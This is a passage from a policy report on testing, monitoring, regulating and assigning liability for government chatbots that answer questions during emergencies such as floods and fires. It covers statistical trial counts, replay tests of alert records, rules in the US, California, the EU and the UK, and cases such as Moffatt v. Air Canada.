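Testers should ask every important question in several wordings and languages, and repeat each wording enough times to find rare faults. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in ten, testers have a 41% chance of seeing it in five tries and need 29 tries for a 95% chance.

Repeat tests have to use the same settings as the public service. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make results vary less, because this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. Testers should also switch off any cache of stored answers for most of the repeats. Otherwise they will keep getting the same stored answer and mistake this for consistency in the chatbot.

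Testers also need similar questions that should get different answers. They can change the street, the hazard or the time in a question and check that the chatbot's instruction changes too. Two addresses on opposite sides of an evacuation boundary make an especially good pair.

### Replaying recorded alerts

Replay tests like Fadurudeen's, which run recorded conditions and alerts through the chatbot, should cover every state in which an alert record can be:

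| Recorded state | What the chatbot receives | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Present | An active alert that covers the address | The alert, its expiry time and the official instructions |
| Absent | A successful query that finds nothing | No alert found, with the source and time, and no invented hazard |
| Expired | An alert past its expiry time | The alert has lapsed, without a claim that the danger is over |
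| Cancelled | An alert and a later Cancel message | The issuer has withdrawn the alert |
| Test | An alert with the status Test or Exercise | No report of a real hazard |
| Unavailable | A failed query | The chatbot can't tell whether an alert is active |

The chatbot's clock has to be set to the recorded time, or every old alert will look expired. Testers also need copies of the official web pages from that time, so that the search doesn't return today's pages alongside alerts from last winter's storm. The most revealing cases are just beyond an alert's limits, such as an address just outside the alert area or a question asked one minute after the alert expires.

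Fadurudeen's weather study is a workable model for building such a set. His software drew cases at random from each combination of hazard and severity, using a fixed seed so that others could repeat the draw. Where a group had too few alerts, he reported the shortfall instead of filling it with easier cases. He has released the cases, code and responses, so an agency could start from them. The agency's own recorder should run all year on a server that doesn't go into sleep mode.

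An agency may have no alert on file for a rare hazard such as a dam failure, and would have to write one in the standard format for the test. Success with an invented alert is weaker evidence than success with a real one, but the test can still expose a chatbot that ignores the most severe category.

### Rehearsing overload and failure

Replay tests check only the chatbot's answers, so an agency can also run a live exercise to test the whole service. For one afternoon, the agency can send the chatbot as many questions as it would expect during a storm, while volunteers act as residents and real call-takers receive the conversations the chatbot passes on. Malawi's chatbot peaked at about eighteen times its average use, so a test at twice the normal load would be too small.

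During the exercise, the organisers should disconnect the alert feed, then the model's supplier, and then the call centre. They can time how long the static page takes to appear, and check whether the adviser receives the user's address and earlier answers and whether the duty officer can publish a pinned notice at night without help. Test alerts should carry the Exercise status, which also lets the organisers check that the chatbot doesn't announce them to real users.

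A New York City policy that could have served as a model required every public application to pass a performance test before release, with stated response times and the quality assurance director's approval. When the New York City Comptroller asked for the results and approvals for the latest releases, the technology office supplied some recent stress, endurance and stability tests after the auditors' final meeting with officials. Several response times missed the benchmarks the auditors applied. The office had released the software anyway, so a testing rule also needs to give someone the power to stop a launch when software fails.

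### Testing again after changes

A new model, prompt, cut-off or set of pages can break something that used to work. The Government Digital Service measures every change to GOV.UK Chat against fixed datasets and abandons changes that don't help. It also has experts review conversation logs, and it worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on deliberate attempts to make the chatbot misbehave. AVA's developer, Tom Martin, expects regular checks because suppliers keep retiring the models AVA uses. An agency's contract should therefore forbid the vendor from changing the model without notice.

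To compare the old version with the new one, testers should put the same questions to both and calculate the difference in score on each question. Miller shows that this is more precise than comparing two overall scores, because both versions tend to do badly on the same questions. In one of his examples, this method cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third.

But each attempt at the test requires fresh questions. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of answering 300 independent questions without a failure. If the vendor may try ten times with new random questions and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40%. If the vendor sees the questions between attempts, a pass is even weaker evidence of reliability. The agency should publish the failed attempts along with the successful one.

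### How many trials are enough

Suppose a chatbot gives no dangerous answer in *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

When a chatbot passes every trial, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate depends on the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Meeting the 99.5% pass mark for "you can stay" takes about 600. If all of Alaska's 16 questions were answered correctly, the upper limit would still be 17%.

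The usual formula for a margin of error, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), doesn't work for a perfect score because it gives a margin of zero whether the test had 16 questions or 16,000. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this method for any test with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Demanding a spotless record can also fail a good chatbot. One with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still make at least one error in 300 trials about a quarter of the time. A larger test can allow a few failures, provided that the agency fixes the number in advance:

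| Failures allowed | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

With 630 trials and two failures allowed, the same good chatbot would pass 97% of the time.

All these figures assume independent trials, and thirty questions about one storm are not independent. They depend on the same alert record, the same map and the same few pages. If the chatbot misreads the county code, it may get all thirty wrong, and if it reads the code correctly, the other 29 successes add little. A common approximation for the number of independent trials that a test is worth is:

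*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of questions per storm and *r* is the correlation between results within a storm, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If a chatbot answers 300 questions without a failure, 30 about each of ten storms, and *r* is 0.1, the answers are equivalent to about 77 independent trials and the failure rate could be nearly 4%. If *r* is 1, they are equivalent to ten trials and the failure rate could be 26%.

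Miller measured the effect on real tests. A reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages had a margin of error three times as large as the simple formula gives, so it was only about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. Translating questions has a similar effect. A mathematics test with the same 250 problems in ten languages has 2,500 questions, but its margin of error was 1.9 times what the simple formula gives, so it was about as precise as a test with 700 independent questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this by resampling whole groups of questions.

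A perfect score, however, leaves no errors from which to estimate *r*, so the cautious choice is to count each storm as one observation. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of whether LLMs refer people with mental health symptoms to professionals, did the same with symptoms. It reworded each questionnaire item five times, then averaged the results for each of 42 symptoms and treated the sample as 42 observations.

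By that count, the best published replay test is far too small to support crisis use. Fadurudeen's full system gave no false reassurance according to his final labels, but with 59 independent events, the true rate could still be about 5%, ten times what the pass mark allows. No single county has 600 storms to test on, but a national recorder could collect that many events fairly quickly, since Fadurudeen's 59 came from less than a day of actual recording across 61 cities. Most would be common alerts such as coastal advisories, so testers would still have to report results for tornadoes and wildfires separately.

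Repeating questions can't make up for having too few. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

### Scoring the answers

The score has to reflect the harm each error could do. Under the rule for answering, the penalty is 200 for a wrong "you can stay", 20 for a wrong "leave" and 1 for a handover. Suppose one chatbot gets 96 of 100 evacuation questions right, hands over three and wrongly tells one person to stay. Its total penalty is 203. Another gets 88 right and hands over the other 12, for a total penalty of 12. The second chatbot helps fewer people directly but is much safer.

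Any weighting of the test results is a matter of judgement, so the agency should publish the raw counts too. It should report accuracy and answer rate separately, each with its denominator. A good result on preparedness questions must not offset a bad one on evacuation questions.

At least two experts should label each answer, without knowing which version of the chatbot produced it. They need to agree on what the labels mean before they see any results. If two reviewers each spend two minutes on each of 3,000 answers, the labelling takes 200 hours in total.

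LLM judges could do most of this grading, but an agency has to check them against the expert labels first, because Fadurudeen's automated measure missed most of the false reassurance. The 3/*n* rule also applies to judges. To show that it misses fewer than 5% of dangerous answers, a judge must catch every one in a sample of about 60. A decent chatbot may not produce that many, so the testers may have to write some and mix them with the chatbot's answers.

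*SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to grade answers about natural hazards when there is no agreed correct answer to compare them with. It includes 1,412 questions and answers about seven hazards for 40 kinds of professional, such as hydraulic engineers. An LLM splits each answer into single claims and picks out the hazard, place, timeline and intensity. Three LLM judges then vote on whether the source text supports each of these details. The system also measures how much an answer changes when the question changes, whether it addresses the question, and how much it relied on the retrieved text.

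To check the judges, ten people graded 50 answers, two people to each. The table shows how often two graders agreed on each detail:

| Detail | Two people | A person and GPT-4o | A person and Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| Location | 86% | 77% | 73% |
| Intensity | 78% | 75% | 59% |
| Timeline | 52% | 45% | 40% |

The model judges and the human graders both did well on the hazard and badly on the timeline. One answer predicted effects over the "next 30–50 years", a range that wasn't in its source. The human graders accepted it because it gave a timeline, GPT-4o called the detail not applicable, and Qwen3-8B rejected it. The instructions evidently allowed all three readings.

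The correlation between two people's relevance scores was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement, and between a person's and GPT-4o's it was 0.33. Shomee and colleagues conclude that their automated measures can reasonably stand in for human judgement. That does little to help the timeline, because an automated judge that matches people who disagree with each other half the time isn't reliable enough to approve a chatbot.

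SCORE would need changes before it could grade emergency answers. The hazard makes up 60% of the specificity score and the timeline only 10%, so an answer whose only fault is an unsupported time would still score 90%. A wrong time in an evacuation order can be deadly, though this weighting may suit long-term planning. The judges also check claims against the retrieved text and don't test whether they are true. An emergency version should use ordinary software to compare times and places with the alert record, and leave the LLM to judge matters such as clarity.

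### Watching the chatbot during an event

No test set will include every question people ask during a real storm. The Government Digital Service monitors GOV.UK Chat automatically and flags possible problems for human review, but it hasn't published how quickly that review happens. MyCity's staff worked from weekly reports, which would be too infrequent for a fire that lasts two days.

Reviewers need to see a sample of answers within minutes. If a fault affects 5% of answers, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty answer. Six reviewers who each take a minute per answer can check the sample in ten minutes. They should also check every answer that tells someone there is no alert or no need to leave, if there are few enough to review.

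A program can find some faults quickly by asking the chatbot questions with known answers. Every minute, it could pick an active alert, ask about one address inside the alert area and one outside, and compare the replies with the alert record. This wouldn't catch an error in the record itself, so the agency also needs reports from the public. A button marked "This is wrong or dangerous" that sends reports straight to the duty officer would be more useful than star ratings, because a low rating doesn't distinguish a dangerous answer from an annoying one.

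The staff should decide beforehand what will make them restrict the chatbot, so that nobody has to debate it during the emergency. The following criteria are a starting point:

| What the staff see | What they do |
|---|---|
| One confirmed answer that denies an active alert or evacuation order | Replace generated answers on conditions and personal instructions with the pinned notice |
| An alert feed that has failed or gone out of date | Have the chatbot say that it can't check alerts, and link to the live source |
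| Dangerous answers on several subjects, or a fault whose cause nobody can find | Switch off all generated answers and show the static page |
| Answers that take longer than 15 seconds for five minutes | Stop answering questions that can wait |

Staff should restrict the chatbot after even one bad answer in a sample of 60, because a repeated error could lead to deaths, while half an hour of restriction does little harm if the pinned notice is good. One bad answer doesn't prove that the chatbot has fallen below its pass mark. Even at a failure rate of 0.5%, a sample that size would contain at least one error about a quarter of the time. Staff should restore the service only after they have found the cause and rerun the failed question, its rewordings and the replay tests.

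After testing, the agency should publish the number of questions, independent events, errors and refusals, and how long each fault lasted. Alaska's court team has published its test questions, so outsiders can judge their quality. Neither the published results of GOV.UK Chat's pilots nor the New York audit describes a simulated crisis. Fadurudeen's study is the nearest equivalent.

### The objection that testing takes too long

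Officials in New York argued that a chatbot improves through use. "You can't live in a lab", Mayor Eric Adams said, adding that technology needs a real environment to fix its flaws, StateScoop reported. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company Nuvalence worked on the chatbot, said of concerns about it, "let's work through it, but not as a means to slow things down", according to The Markup.

The argument for launching early has some merit. Real users ask questions that testers don't anticipate, and a chatbot that hasn't launched can't help people stuck in a phone queue. Careful testing can also take much longer than planned. AVA was meant to take three months but took well over fifteen, which a consultant on the project attributed to the work needed to get it right.

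Routine use doesn't show an agency how its chatbot will perform in an emergency. Months of questions about pet adoption won't reveal how it handles a cancelled flood warning. If those faults first appear during a real emergency, the people who find them will be in danger. Running the tests also costs little. At the price Fadurudeen paid, 3,000 replays would cost about $24 in model fees. Most of the expense is human review, and 200 hours of review would take one person five weeks.

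An agency can avoid much of the delay by widening the chatbot's scope in stages. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) describes a "Scan > Pilot > Scale" approach, in which GOV.UK Chat went through pilots before its wider release. Alaska's team had wanted AVA to match the staff who help people by phone, but settled for a narrower goal because some answers were still inaccurate or incomplete.

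An agency can release an emergency chatbot in stages based on the four types of question. It can start with questions about preparedness and aid after a disaster, because the answers change slowly and checking them against their pass marks takes fewer trials. It can add questions about current conditions once the chatbot passes the replay tests. Requests for personal instructions come last, and only where the chatbot has live evacuation data. The public gets useful answers at each stage while the agency gathers evidence for the next.

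People will ask about emergencies at every stage of the release. Someone who sees a fire agency's chat box will type "do I have to leave" even if the page says the service covers only brush clearance. Before even the narrowest release, the chatbot therefore has to pass the tests for recognising danger, telling users that it can't see alerts and referring them to someone who can help.

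## What existing rules require

Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom don't appear to have written any rules specifically for government chatbots in emergencies. All three have general rules on AI. The questions here are whether those rules cover a chatbot that informs the public during a fire or flood, and whether they require testing, up-to-date information and a way to reach a human.

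### The US federal memorandum

The main rule for US federal agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), also known as M-25-21. It doesn't bind states, counties or cities, which run many of the chatbots people would use in a disaster. Its definition of AI also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, such as scripted chatbots.

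The strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action whose effect is significant, binding, material or legal, in matters such as human health, public safety or access to critical government services. A chatbot that tells a family whether their street is under an evacuation order seems to qualify, because the family may decide whether to leave based on its answer.

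The definition doesn't specify whose decision counts, but a footnote refers to "the relevant type of agency action or decision". If only the agency's decisions count, the family's choice to stay is irrelevant, although giving safety advice could itself be considered an agency action. OMB also recognises that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision, but that passage doesn't widen the definition. Agencies classify their own systems, so they will probably choose the narrow reading, which means less work for them.

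OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for an agency decision or action. Applied to questions people might ask in a disaster, the list gives uneven results:

| Question | Does the list cover it? |
|---|---|
| "How much brush should I clear?" | No |
| "Is the river road flooded?" | Unclear, because the list covers only "safety-critical functions" of emergency services |
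| "Must I leave?" | Also unclear, though the case is stronger |
| "Do my symptoms mean I have the virus?" | Probably, as diagnosis or risk assessment, if the chatbot is part of a patient's healthcare |
| "Can you help me apply for disaster aid?" | Probably, because the list includes the ability to apply for critical federal benefits |

The virtual assistant FEMA wants for aid applications would therefore probably be presumed high-impact, while a federal chatbot that only reported open roads might not be. America.gov could enter the category in 2027, when it is due to add forms and renewals. The list depends mostly on whether the government is deciding something about a person, which is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong answer about a flood could do.

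If an agency classifies its chatbot as high-impact, it must test the chatbot before launch in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". If the agency lacks access to the vendor's code, it can do this by asking the chatbot questions and observing the answers. The agency must also assess the chatbot's likely effects and have someone in the agency who didn't work on it review that assessment. A replay test would fit these requirements well, but OMB doesn't require a simulated emergency or set a pass mark.

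The requirements on human involvement were plainly designed for decisions about individuals. Staff must oversee the system, and people affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to timely human review and an appeal when appropriate. That helps someone whose aid application has been refused, but not someone who needs to know whether a road is open, because there is no decision to appeal. OMB doesn't require a phone number in the chat window, or even a notice that the user is talking to an AI.

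OMB does not set a maximum age for information. Agencies must monitor a high-impact system for changes in its data and context of use, but the human reviews need only be "periodic". They must also reassess the system after a significant modification, which can include a change in the conditions of use. An agency could reasonably treat a hurricane as such a change for a chatbot built to answer passport questions, though OMB gives no similar example.

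Agencies can be excused from the minimum practices in two ways. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". In a new outbreak, an official might well argue for a waiver because testing would delay urgent information. The agency would have to put its reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

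### How agencies classify their chatbots

Federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register built from OMB's data, lists 3,611 uses for 2025, of which 445 are high-impact. In another 110 cases, an agency decided that a use OMB presumes to be high-impact was not.

Few public information chatbots can be in the high-impact group. Government Executive (2025) reported that the Department of Health and Human Services listed more than two dozen chatbot projects in its 2024 inventory, some for the public and some for staff. In its 2025 inventory, the department classed only two of its 447 AI uses as high-impact, so at most two of those chatbots can be in the group. The Interior Department, whose agencies fight wildfires and report earthquakes, states in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* that it has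 no high-impact AI. Across the government, however, agencies class some chatbots as high-impact and others not, according to Government Executive (2026).

The most relevant entry is a plan by the General Services Administration (GSA) to use AI in a public contact centre that handles over 2 million inquiries a year. GSA expects the centre to keep running "even during national crises" and wants AI to reduce the number of calls, emails and chats. On its web page, GSA lists the project as pre-deployment but does not say whether it considers the project high-impact.

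The classification also determines what the public can learn about testing. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report on testing, independent review and fail-safes only for fully deployed high-impact uses. Agencies may also report some widely used commercial tools collectively, including those for "searching for agency information using a knowledge retrieval system". That phrase describes a RAG chatbot fairly well, though it was probably meant for staff tools.

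Agencies gave no answer about pre-deployment testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses. They reported established testing for 45 and testing in progress for 82. A missing answer doesn't prove that nobody tested the system, and some of the 445 were pilots or projects still in development, for which OMB didn't require an answer.

The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, shows how much discretion agencies have. It updated its AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline for putting the safeguards in place. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department downgraded several systems from high-impact. It justified downgrading one of them, a tool for searching visa records, by arguing that the tool was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision.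 An agency could make the same argument about almost any RAG chatbot.

The department lowered another system's risk rating without giving a reason and erased the safeguards it had previously reported for that system. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that "the file gets thinner" when the department lowers a rating. The department also deleted, without explanation, the entry for AskTSA, which sorts travellers' questions for human agents at the Transportation Security Administration.

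America.gov opened nine months after the deadline for agencies to submit their 2025 inventories to OMB, so its classification may not appear until the next inventories.

### California

California's rule is narrower but applies more clearly to chatbots. The California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), or SB 896, requires state agencies that use generative AI to communicate directly with people about "government services and benefits" to tell them so and explain how to contact a human employee. *Cal. Gov. Code § 11549.66* (2024), which took effect on 1 January 2025, requires chatbots to display the notice throughout the conversation and audio services to give it at the start and end.

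"Is the Ranch Fire contained?" may or may not count as a question about government services. Firefighting is a government service, but the user is asking about a fire, not how to get help. Cal Fire would be wise to assume that the law applies to every answer, since a permanent notice costs almost nothing. The law does not cover counties and cities, even though they usually issue the evacuation orders.

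An agency can also meet the requirement for human contact with just a link to a page of contact details. The law doesn't require anyone to answer at night or pass the conversation to an adviser, so Ask CAL FIRE could comply without being able to transfer anybody. The contact must be an employee of the agency that runs the chatbot, so someone asking about evacuation may reach Cal Fire when they need the county sheriff.

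SB 896's notice rule doesn't require testing or current information. An earlier draft, the California Legislature's *CA SB896*, would have required state agencies to evaluate automated decision-making systems for risk before adopting them. It would also have applied the notice to all direct communications by AI, not only those about services and benefits. The broader notice would have settled the question about the Ranch Fire, but the risk evaluation might not have covered a chatbot that only gives information. A 2026 bill on the notice rule made little progress, and its author cancelled the final committee hearing in June, according to CalMatters' *AB 2412* (2026).

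California addresses testing through its purchasing process. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), Governor Newsom's 2023 executive order called for risk analyses and procurement blueprints. The March 2024 procurement guidelines advise state agencies to identify a need before they buy, assess the risks, prepare the data, test the model adequately and assign a team to keep evaluating it. This advice is sensible for any software, but it includes no specific test for emergencies.

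### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers most government chatbots but requires very little of them. Under Article 50, the provider must design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. A public body that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name counts as the provider. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt (2026) notes. This duty doesn't include testing the chatbot, offering a human contact or limiting how old its information can be.

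The Act's much stricter requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls", to dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances or set their priorities, or to sort patients in emergency healthcare. An information chatbot does none of these things when it tells someone which roads are closed or how to prepare for a flood.

Whether a chatbot is high-risk also depends on the provider's intended purpose. If an agency builds a chatbot for general information and describes it that way, the chatbot wouldn't become high-risk just because thousands of people asked it questions during house fires.

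A change in design could bring a chatbot into the high-risk category for AI that classifies emergency calls. A chatbot that recognises "the stairs are hot" and displays 112, the EU's emergency number, is probably outside that category. If it also judged which messages were most urgent and moved those people to the front of an emergency call queue, it would probably fall inside. The same might be true of an outbreak chatbot that decided who should go to an emergency department. Another high-risk category covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, which could include some forms of disaster aid.

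Providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance, which is close to setting pass marks before choosing a product. They must also declare the systems' accuracy and design them so that operators can oversee them, but this doesn't give users a right to reach an adviser. The Act's data-quality rules cover the data used to train, validate and test a model, and don't clearly extend to an evacuation page that the chatbot retrieves.

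On 24 July 2026 the EU published amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The amendments postponed the requirements for the high-risk categories described here from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out. They also clarified a grace period for systems already on the market. They didn't postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes.

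### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its central government relies mainly on a transparency standard and a handbook.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires government departments to publish a record of certain algorithmic tools, including those that interact directly with the public, such as GOV.UK Chat. The template includes a tool's purpose, design, data, human oversight and risks. Outsiders could learn from a good record how often the index refreshes and what the chatbot does when someone reports a flood, but the standard sets no minimum requirement for either. The standard is mandatory under government policy, not by statute, and most local councils can choose whether to take part.

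The AI Playbook for the UK Government, published in February 2025, goes further but is only guidance. It advises teams to keep meaningful human control. Because nobody can review a chatbot's answers before users see them, it also advises testing the product fully before launch and checking it regularly afterwards. The playbook advises against using generative AI on its own in high-risk areas where it could harm someone's health or wellbeing, or as the only source when accuracy is essential. A chatbot that composed its own evacuation advice would go against that guidance. It would be much easier to defend a chatbot that copied an official order word for word.

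In the UK, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires the main local responders, such as councils, police forces and fire services, to maintain arrangements for warning, informing and advising the public in emergencies. The duty applies whatever channel they use, so a council that relied on a chatbot would have to consider whether it was good enough. The Government Digital Service, which operates GOV.UK Chat, is not one of those responders, so it does not have this duty.

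### Binding rules, guidance and gaps

| Safeguard | Binding rule | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | California state agencies, for services and benefits; the EU | UK AI Playbook |
| Testing before launch | US federal agencies, for high-impact AI; the EU from December 2027, for high-risk AI | California procurement guidelines; UK AI Playbook |
| Oversight by staff | The same US and EU rules | UK AI Playbook |
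| Details of how to contact a person | California state agencies, for services and benefits | None |
| A public record of the system | US federal agencies; UK central government, as a matter of policy | None |
| A test under emergency conditions | None | None |
| A maximum age for information | None | None |
| A check of live official alerts, and a clear message when it fails | None | None |
| The emergency number for a user in danger | None | None |
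| Enough staff to answer the people the chatbot hands over | None | None |

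## Who is liable for a wrong answer

None of these rules compensates people harmed by a wrong answer. An injured resident would have to sue under general law, which judges developed for human officials. Nobody appears to have brought a claim over a government chatbot's answer in an emergency, so lawyers have to predict the outcome from other cases, the best known of which is about an airline ticket.

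### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's real policy, which allowed no reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its staff later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

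Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and mostly won. The decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), rests on negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a claimant must show that the other side owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement. The claimant must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result.

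Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The award was C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares listed in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so Moffatt should have received slightly more.)

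The decision carries little weight as a precedent. In *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a private law mailing list, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) was more critical, calling it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not submit the contract terms that it said protected it, so Rivers could not examine either properly.

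The ruling against Air Canada doesn't automatically apply to governments. Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, but a resident who asks about a flood isn't buying anything. Governments also often have legal immunity, which Air Canada did not. Rivers's point about checking answers applies more readily, because many government chatbots tell people to verify answers against a linked page, and Air Canada's chatbot had also supplied a link.

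### Wrong advice from US officials

Estoppel is a rule that stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably relied on it. US courts seldom apply it to the federal government, for reasons the Supreme Court gave in three cases.

In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), farmers in Idaho told a federal insurer's local agents that they were reseeding winter wheat land with spring wheat. The agents assured them the whole crop was insurable. After a drought destroyed it, the insurer refused to pay because a published regulation excluded reseeded wheat. The Supreme Court sided with the insurer, holding that people who deal with the government bear the risk that its agents have exceeded their authority.

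In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a healthcare provider followed incorrect advice from a Medicare contractor and had to repay the money it received as a result. The Court thought the provider should not have relied on advice that was only spoken. It reasoned that putting advice in writing makes the author reflect and lets others review it. A chatbot's answer is in writing, but nobody has reflected on it, and usually nobody reviews it before the user acts.

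In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, and staff gave him an old rule and an outdated form. He lost six months of benefits, worth about $4,000. The Supreme Court refused to restore them because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out only money that Congress has appropriated, and an official's mistake can't change that.

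If FEMA's planned virtual assistant wrongly told a survivor that a holiday home qualified for housing aid, a claim for the money would almost certainly fail under *Richmond*. In criminal cases, however, wrong official advice can be a defence. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after a state commission told them they could. A resident prosecuted for ignoring an evacuation order might have a similar defence if an official chatbot had said there was no order, although no court seems to have considered this.

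### The lighthouse

An injured person will usually want damages for negligence. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows some of these claims by making the federal government liable for its employees' carelessness where a private person would be liable under state law. But two of its exclusions matter a great deal for chatbots.

One exclusion in the Federal Tort Claims Act covers claims "arising out of" misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court held that this includes careless false statements as well as deliberate ones. But in *Block v. Neal* (1983), it let a woman sue over the government's poor supervision of her house's construction, because she was not complaining about bad information. Courts have not fully settled whether the exclusion applies to physical injuries as well as financial losses.

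The other exclusion protects discretionary functions. Courts ask whether the official had a choice and, if so, whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy, such as how to spend a limited budget. The exclusion doesn't protect an official who breaks a specific, mandatory rule, because the official had no choice about following it.

*Brown v. United States* (1986) applied this exclusion to weather information. Lobstermen had drowned in a storm that the National Weather Service did not forecast. A wind sensor on one of its buoys was broken at the time. A trial judge awarded their families $1.25 million, but an appeals court reversed the award because the service's choices about collecting data and forecasting were discretionary.

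The best precedent for an injured resident is *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955). A tugboat ran aground off Louisiana after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working. If the light failed, the Coast Guard had to take care to discover the failure and either repair the light or warn people.

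### A resident who stayed home

Suppose a county orders a neighbourhood to evacuate because of a fire at 2:30 p.m. At 3:10, a resident asks an official chatbot whether her street is under an evacuation order, and it says no. She stays, and the fire injures her.

If a federal agency runs the chatbot, her lawyer will compare it to the lighthouse. The agency chose to offer the service, invited people to rely on it, and failed to notice that the chatbot's connection to the evacuation record had stopped working. Checking whether an evacuation order is in force, like checking whether a light is on, also takes much less judgement than forecasting a storm. The government will reply that she is really complaining about a false statement, and that how often the agency refreshed its data was a matter of budget and policy.

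She would probably lose if her only evidence were the chatbot's answer. Her case would be much stronger if a monitor had reported the broken connection at 1 p.m. and nobody had acted, or if staff had broken a written rule to check the live record before denying that an order existed. This gives agencies a bad incentive, because a specific safety rule makes them easier to sue than a vague promise to use reasonable care. Two narrower laws could also protect the government. One bars claims for flood damage connected with federal flood control, and the other protects discretionary acts under the main disaster relief statute.

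State law applies if the county or state runs the chatbot, and it varies widely:

- **California** gives public bodies immunity for misrepresentation, but its supreme court held in *Johnson v. State* (1968) that this covers financial and commercial harm, so it would not stop an injury claim. The state's Emergency Services Act then protects discretionary acts in emergency work, which could.
- **Texas** lets people sue over injuries from the use of "tangible personal property". Its supreme court has held that information is not tangible, so a claim over a chatbot's words would probably fail at the start.
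- **New York** requires a special relationship between the public body and the injured person, which can arise from direct contact and justified reliance. In *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983), a woman reported a burglar to 911 and heard that help was coming "right away". The call-taker had recorded the wrong address, and the intruder killed her. The state's highest court upheld an award of $800,000.

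*De Long* is the closest of these to the evacuation example, because official reassurance may have kept the woman from escaping. But a New York court could see an important difference, because a 911 call-taker promises to send help while a chatbot only gives information.

The resident also has to prove what the chatbot told her. She can't do this just by asking the same question later, since the answer may be different. She must then show that she would have left if the answer had been right. If her phone had received an official alert or a deputy had knocked on her door, the county would argue that the chatbot made no difference. Many states would also reduce her damages if she had ignored smoke at the end of the street.

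### The United Kingdom

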